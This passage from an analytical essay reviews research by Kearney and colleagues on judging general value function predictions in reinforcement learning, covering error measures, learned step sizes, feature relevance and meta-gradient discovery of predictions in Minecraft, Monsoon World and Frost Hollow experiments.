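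The touch-left and touch-right predictions all used the same kinds of features, including the pixels, which held enough information to learn reasonable estimates. They differed only in which touch estimate was their cumulant. Those based on the tracking estimate had a slightly higher RUPEE, but the small difference barely reflected how poor they were.

When the agent turns left at a wall, the wall ends up on its right. The touch-right prediction based on the tracking estimate rose too early, before the agent had turned and the wall was on its right. The touch-left prediction based on the same estimate also rose, even when the wall was on the right. In the thesis version of these results, Kearney notes that the predictions based on tile-coded touch matched the room better and less often indicated a wall on the left when there was none.

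A tracking estimate produces such errors because its input is constant, so it does not depend on which way the agent is facing. Suppose the agent has just touched the wall in front of it, so the estimate is high. Turning left does not change the weight, so the estimate stays high although there is now open floor ahead. The agent therefore learns a touch-left prediction that a left turn will be followed by a high touch estimate. This prediction matches its cumulant but wrongly indicates a wall to the left. RUPEE could not reveal the mistake because it compares each prediction with its own cumulant, which in this case was the tracking estimate, the wrong thing to predict.

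Kearney and colleagues conclude that neither low RUPEE nor low return error guarantees a useful prediction. The Minecraft results support this only for RUPEE, because they include no return errors for the touch predictions. A comparison with the actual walls, which is a check of accuracy, exposed the bad prediction. The case against return error still depends on the pulse and the robot arm.

The experiment was also limited to one simple room, and the agent's predictions fed only into other predictions, so the results do not show how much worse it would have acted. The constant input was an obviously poor candidate, so the results also do not show how often RUPEE would mislead an engineer choosing between more serious ones. The room's simplicity did let Kearney and colleagues find out where the walls were at every step, which they acknowledge is impossible in many of the settings where people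 would want to use GVFs.

### Accuracy and usefulness in other models

Kearney argues in the thesis that the problem affects all modelling in machine learning, and mentions laser welding and self-driving vehicles as fields where engineers judge GVFs by their error. Kearney does not test this wider claim there, but research on other kinds of model offers some evidence.

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of how its actions change the world and uses the model to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that researchers train these models to predict the next state but want them to help the agent earn reward. They compared prediction and reward across 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a simulated cheetah run. On recordings of expert performance, models that gave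 a higher probability to what happened next tended to earn more reward. On data from the full range of possible states, prediction and reward had no clear relationship.

Lambert and colleagues then took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's prediction score improved slightly. Like the constant input, this was a bad model that researchers had set out to find. But it is better evidence that a more accurate model can be less useful, because both versions made real forecasts and the reward measured how useful those forecasts were.

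Their other results suggest that accuracy matters most in the states a task depends on. When they gave states near the best path more weight in training, the agent learned to balance the pole from less data. But this weighting required knowing the best path in advance, and an agent usually doesn't know it.

An agent's own choices can widen the gap between a model's accuracy and its usefulness. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe that an agent may seek out the few states where a generally accurate model is wrong, or behave in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. They proposed training the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. An algorithm loosely based on this objective performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks that were hard to explore.

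Training a model for the reward in one task may not help with the next. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still describes the mismatch as unresolved, often acceptable for a single task but critical when the environment changes. This is a difficulty for predictive knowledge because Kearney and colleagues want agents to learn predictions they can reuse in new tasks.

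Accurate sequence models have also failed when reused. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated planets orbiting a sun. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, the researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet. It predicted force poorly, and the law of gravity implied by its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the data the researchers used.

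Vafa and colleagues explain such failures with a test that repeatedly adapts a model to small artificial datasets and examines how it generalises. The simplest version checks whether the model treats two inputs alike when they lead to the same underlying state, and differently when they do not. A model that gave every input the same answer would pass the first check and fail the second, so the test would detect something like the constant input. On the board game Othello, models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, rather than by where the pieces were. That grouping is enough to predict a legal move, but it loses information that another task might need.

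Like the touch-left prediction, the orbit model did well by its own measure and failed when it had to support something else. But the orbit model really did predict the orbits, while the touch-left prediction scored well by tracking rather than predicting. The orbit model shows that a model can predict one thing well without learning what it would need to predict another. It does not show that a less accurate model would have been more useful, as the altered pole-balancing model does. The results for a transformer trained only on orbits may not apply to models trained on much broader data. But among the models Vafa and colleagues compared, those that did better on their test also did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the underlying state.

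## Judging predictions by what was learned and by their use

Kearney and colleagues could check the Minecraft predictions against the actual walls, but an agent usually has no map to check against. So they looked for evidence in the learner's weights and step sizes. In separate work, Kearney tried to let the part of the agent that chooses actions determine what the agent predicts.

### A step size for each weight

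In the examples so far, one step size α applied to every weight. Kearney had helped develop a method, TIDBD, that gives each weight wᵢ its own step size αᵢ and keeps adjusting it as the agent learns. The 2022 article extends this method to off-policy predictions. Its core update is

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδφᵢωᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, φᵢ is the feature, and θ is a small constant that sets how fast step sizes can change. The term ωᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as the recent changes, the product δφᵢωᵢ is positive and the step size rises. If it pushes the other way, the step size falls.

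Suppose a feature is on, its step size is 0.1 and ωᵢ starts at 0. An error of 0.4 raises both the weight and ωᵢ by 0.04. If the next error is 0.3, β rises by θ × 0.3 × 0.04, because one larger step would have corrected the weight sooner. If it is −0.3, β falls by the same amount, because the first step was probably too large.

Kearney and colleagues add two safeguards from an earlier method called AutoStep. One divides each change by a slowly fading record of the largest recent change, so that a sudden jump in the signal cannot distort the step sizes. They suggest a θ of 0.01, which limits each update to changing a step size by at most about 1 per cent. The other safeguard shrinks the step sizes whenever an update would overshoot its target.

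A step size that has become small suggests the agent has learned what it can from that feature. A large weight means the feature contributes a lot to the estimate. Kearney and colleagues combine the two in a measure of feature relevance, |w|/α, which is high for a feature with a large, settled weight. A weight of 0.6 with a step size of 0.01 scores 60, while the same weight with a step size of 0.3 scores 2.

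Kearney's thesis provides other evidence that learned step sizes carry information about inputs. Kearney added noisy features to a prediction task on a robotic arm, and the method reduced the step sizes for those features.

### The Minecraft results

Kearney and colleagues repeated the Minecraft experiment with adaptive step sizes, again 30 times. Late in learning, the step sizes of the two touch predictions did not differ appreciably, so step sizes alone could not identify the prediction with the constant input, but |w|/α could. This ratio rose for both predictions as their step sizes fell, but stayed low for the constant input because its weight was small.

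For the touch-left and touch-right predictions, step sizes were enough to distinguish those built on the tracking estimate from the others. Those built on the tracking estimate kept an average step size of about 0.25 throughout, while the step sizes of the others decayed as they learned. A likely reason is that the tracking estimate drifts up and down with recent touches, so predictions built on it miss in the same direction several times in a row, which keeps their step sizes high.

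This second result comes closer to testing use, because it detects a fault in the touch prediction from the problems it causes in the predictions that depend on that one. The |w|/α score for touch itself describes only the learner's state, so a designer has to infer from it whether the prediction will help with anything.

That inference is not very secure. The weight on a constant input settles near the average of what it predicts, so a small weight may only show that the agent seldom touched a wall. If the agent touches something on 10 per cent of steps, the weight settles near 0.1, and with a step size of 0.01 the score is 10. In a cramped room where it touches something on 90 per cent of steps, the same uninformative input would score 90. Each touch also changes the estimate less as the step size falls. In the earlier example, one touch raised the estimate from 0.1 to 0.55, but with a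 step size of 0.01 it would rise only to 0.109. By the end of the experiment, the constant-input estimate may have barely responded to touches.

The score also depends on units. Measuring an elbow angle in degrees instead of radians would multiply the weights by 57 and leave the normalised step sizes unchanged, so the score would be 57 times higher for the same prediction. Kearney and colleagues give no threshold for a good score, and no single threshold could work for every signal. They tried the measure in one world, with estimates that were weighted sums of features. It is less clear which weights to inspect in a deep network, where the features also change during learning.

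### A tracking estimate that would score well

The constant input was easy to detect because its weight was small. A tracking estimate would more naturally use the signal's current value as its only feature. Kearney and colleagues did not test this, but we can infer what would happen from the update rule.

With a discount of 0.3, the ten-step pulse from the previous section gives its feature a large weight and a small step size, which is the pattern that feature relevance scores highly. While the pulse is on, it stays on at the next step nine times out of ten, so temporal-difference learning settles where w = 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9w, which gives a weight of about 1.23. During each pulse the learner makes nine errors of about 0.14, then one of −1.23 when the pulse ends. The large negative error outweighs the agreement among the nine small positive ones, so the step size falls.

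For comparison, a feature that came on one step before the pulse, and so gave warning of it, would get a weight of about 1.37. The current signal has nearly the same weight even though it gives no warning. It is relevant to its own near future because signals tend to persist. So feature relevance would probably miss the kind of tracking estimate with which Kearney and colleagues began their argument.

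### Agents that monitor themselves

In *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, Kearney and colleagues propose that agents use step sizes alongside other signals about their own learning. They argue that an agent must determine whether an estimate is reliable enough to use before it can explain a decision to others. The agent cannot judge this from the estimate alone, because a new GVF that has learned almost nothing outputs a number just as a mature one does.

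The agent could monitor the variance of the return it is predicting. Sherstan (2020), in *Representation and General Value Functions*, developed a way to estimate this variance using further GVFs, so an agent can learn how uncertain a prediction is in much the same way as it learns the prediction. Kearney and colleagues point out that an agent cannot distinguish a poor prediction from a new one by certainty alone, so it should also monitor how much it is still learning. The agent could also monitor White's Unexpected Demon Error, a measure of surprise that filters out errors from ordinary learning and random noise. This measure can reveal a change in the robot's surroundings or a fault in its body. Learned step sizes can also help detect a failed sensor.

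These signals would give an agent some grounds for trusting one estimate over another. They resemble the awareness of one's own reliability that BonJour's clairvoyant lacked. However, the paper is a short perspective piece and includes no experiment on whether agents that monitor themselves make better decisions.

Its evidence about people is more concrete. In studies of bionic arms by Edwards and colleagues, participants repeatedly said they did not trust a system whose predictions they could not see. When the researchers displayed the raw predictions, participants could understand and make good use of them. Parker and colleagues gave people control of a robotic third arm and turned its predictions of motor torque, a sign of impending impact, into vibrations on the skin. With this feedback, users positioned the arm more precisely. In a virtual-reality foraging task, people did better when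 they could hear a machine's predictions of what objects were worth.

Kearney and colleagues conclude that people and machines work together more effectively when the people can perceive the machine's predictions. The studies support this for the predictions their designers chose, but they did not compare anticipatory estimates with tracking ones. They come closer to testing whether a prediction is useful than |w|/α does, because someone had to act on each prediction and the researchers could measure how well that went.

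### Learning what to predict

In those studies, an engineer decided what the machine would predict. In *What Should I Know?*, Kearney, Koop and colleagues (2022) tried to have the agent make this decision. Their agent has a control learner, which estimates how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It bases these estimates on the agent's observations and the outputs of its GVFs. Another set of adjustable numbers, called meta-weights, determines the cumulant and policy of each GVF. When the control learner makes an error, the agent changes the meta-weights in the direction that would have reduced the squared error, a procedure called meta-gradient descent.

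Suppose a GVF's cumulant is m times the reading of a heat sensor, which is currently 1, and its step size is 0.1. Increasing m by a small amount would raise the GVF's next estimate by 0.1 times that amount. If the control learner multiplies the estimate by 2 when it values an action, the action's value would rise by 0.2 times that amount. If the value was too low by 0.5, the agent increases m in proportion to 0.5 × 0.2, so the GVF comes to predict a signal that depends more on heat. The agent would decrease m if the value had been too high.

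Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, had already used meta-gradients to choose the cumulants and discounts of GVFs. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction that a neural network learns to improve its internal features, and the network does not use the prediction itself to choose actions. Kearney and colleagues instead wanted the control learner to receive the predictions as inputs, so that its errors would directly affect what was predicted.

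The method still relies on an error measure, the control learner's error in predicting reward. This is a better guide to a GVF's usefulness than the GVF's own error, since an input that repeats what the agent already senses would do little to reduce the control learner's error. But an agent that never finds or expects a reward makes no such errors, so it has nothing to learn from. The method is therefore likely to struggle when rewards are rare.

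### Monsoon World

The simpler of the two tests is a farming task called Monsoon World. At each step the agent chooses whether to water its field. Watering earns a reward of 1 in a drought and 0 in a monsoon, and not watering does the reverse. The seasons follow a fixed cycle of two monsoon steps and two drought steps, whatever the agent does. The agent sees only whether its crops grew, which is not enough to tell which season comes next. Without further information, it earns about 0.5 per step, the same as guessing.

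An expert could solve the task with two GVFs, one predicting how long until growth occurs if the agent waters, and the other if it doesn't. The cumulant is 1 when growth occurs, and the discount is 0.9 until then and 0 afterwards. If growth is three steps away, the return is 0.9², or 0.81, and the agent can work out the delay from that value.

Kearney and colleagues gave their agent two GVFs whose policies initially weighted both actions equally. After about a million steps, the agent had solved the task in 29 of 30 runs. In the other run, it earned about 0.5 per step, and its estimates did not follow the seasons. The successful GVFs differed from the expert's. One had a policy of almost never watering, but the other had a policy of watering a fifth of the time, which an expert would probably not have chosen.

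They report that the agent did as well as one with a hand-made solution. The paper describes that second agent in one place as receiving the season itself and in another as receiving an expert's predictions. In an earlier workshop version, *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021) say it received predictions. They also acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the step sizes of the meta-weights, which they chose by trying many values and keeping the best.

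The agent clearly found inputs that helped it act, but it is less clear that they helped because they were predictions. In a fixed cycle, the time since the last drought determines the time until the next one, so a good memory would have helped just as much.

### Frost Hollow

Frost Hollow is harder because rewards are rare. The agent moves along a line with a fire in the middle and a shelter at each end. It gains heat at the fire and receives a reward of 1 when it has gained enough. A wind blows at regular intervals and removes all the agent's heat if it is outside the shelters, so the agent has to leave the fire before the wind starts.

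Here the agent had one GVF, with a fixed discount of 0.9, and meta-gradient descent chose only its cumulant. The control learner was a deep neural network. Over the last 1,000 steps, Kearney and colleagues compared three agents, averaging 30 runs of each:

| Agent | Mean reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned what to predict | 18.7 | 4.2 |
| No predictions | 7 | 2.9 |
| Expert's prediction of the wind | 3.3 | 1.6 |

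They give the maximum as 50, or one reward every 20 steps. Elsewhere the paper says a reward takes at least 50 steps, which would make the maximum 20, but agents in earlier work scored well above that. The paper says a reward needs 12 units of heat, while the thesis gives both 6 and 12.

The advantage over the agent without predictions is 11.7, a little more than twice its standard error of about 5.1, so it is probably real. However, scores varied widely between runs. A standard error of 4.2 over 30 runs implies a standard deviation of about 23, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 50 with a mean of 18.7. If these figures are right, perhaps two in five runs scored close to the maximum and most of the others close to zero. Learning what to predict seems to have made the agent more likely to solve the task, without making it reliable.

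In successful runs, the GVF mainly predicted the agent's own accumulated heat. Kearney and colleagues find this reasonable, because heat leads to reward and an upcoming loss of heat indicates that the wind is coming.

The expert's prediction had worked well in earlier experiments by Butcher and colleagues, where many agents with hand-chosen predictions scored about 30 and the best scored about 40 with a highly specialised representation. Those agents stored their values in a table instead of a neural network. Kearney and colleagues say in the abstract of the published paper that the method did as well as expertly chosen GVFs or better in both tasks. This is true of the expert's GVF as they tested it, but 18.7 is well below what hand-chosen predictions had scored with a representation that suited them.

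Kearney and colleagues conclude that whether a prediction is useful depends on the learner that receives it as well as on the world. The wind was just as predictable for the neural network as for the table, but only the table-based agents benefited from the prediction.

### One task or many

Meta-gradient descent shapes each prediction to suit one control learner maximizing one reward, so usefulness is an awkward test for knowledge that an agent is meant to reuse in new tasks.

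Suppose the agent in Frost Hollow no longer needs heat and has to carry something fragile from one end to the other without being caught in the wind. It would now need a prediction of the wind, but the first task gave it no reason to keep one. It could change its heat prediction into a wind prediction, but then it would have no heat prediction if the old task returned. With only one or two GVFs, the agent cannot store much for later. Kearney leaves open how an agent should decide how many predictions to learn and when to add or remove them.

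One answer is to judge usefulness across many tasks. The closest recent work is *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included five researchers from the 2019 auxiliary-task paper. The team used meta-learning to discover a learning algorithm from the experience of a population of agents in many environments. The algorithm includes predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. They found that some of these predictions anticipated large rewards and others anticipated how random the agent's own choices would be. According to Lehman's *AI that develops its own algorithms* (2025), the algorithm performed better when it had trained on a greater number of distinct environments, and it did well on some tasks it had never encountered.

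This is much stronger evidence than Frost Hollow that predictions chosen for their use can carry over to new tasks. But only a way of learning carried over, including what kinds of thing to predict. An agent in a new environment still has to learn the predictions themselves, so the result does not show that facts learned for one task will be useful for another.

### Other ways of choosing GVFs

Another approach is to generate candidate predictions, test them and replace the worst. In 2018, Schlegel and colleagues had an agent choose GVFs at random and replace some according to how well they were being learned. Kearney criticised this for ignoring how the predictions were used. *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* (2022) partly answers that criticism by measuring how useful each auxiliary task is. Its agents did better than agents with no auxiliary tasks, and it suggests using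 meta-learning to refine the tasks that survive. Kearney's thesis says feature relevance could help with the testing but leaves this to future work, and nobody appears to have tried it since.

Meta-gradients have fared better, though mostly in the form that Veeriah and colleagues gave them. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) uses them to find GVFs that improve a trading agent's internal features, but the predictions don't feed into the agent's decisions, as they would in Kearney's proposal. Engineers also still choose predictions by hand. In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026), one GVF predicts how long a machine will last and others predict how it will fail. These predictions were chosen for a known use, since whoever maintains the machine already knows what they need to predict.
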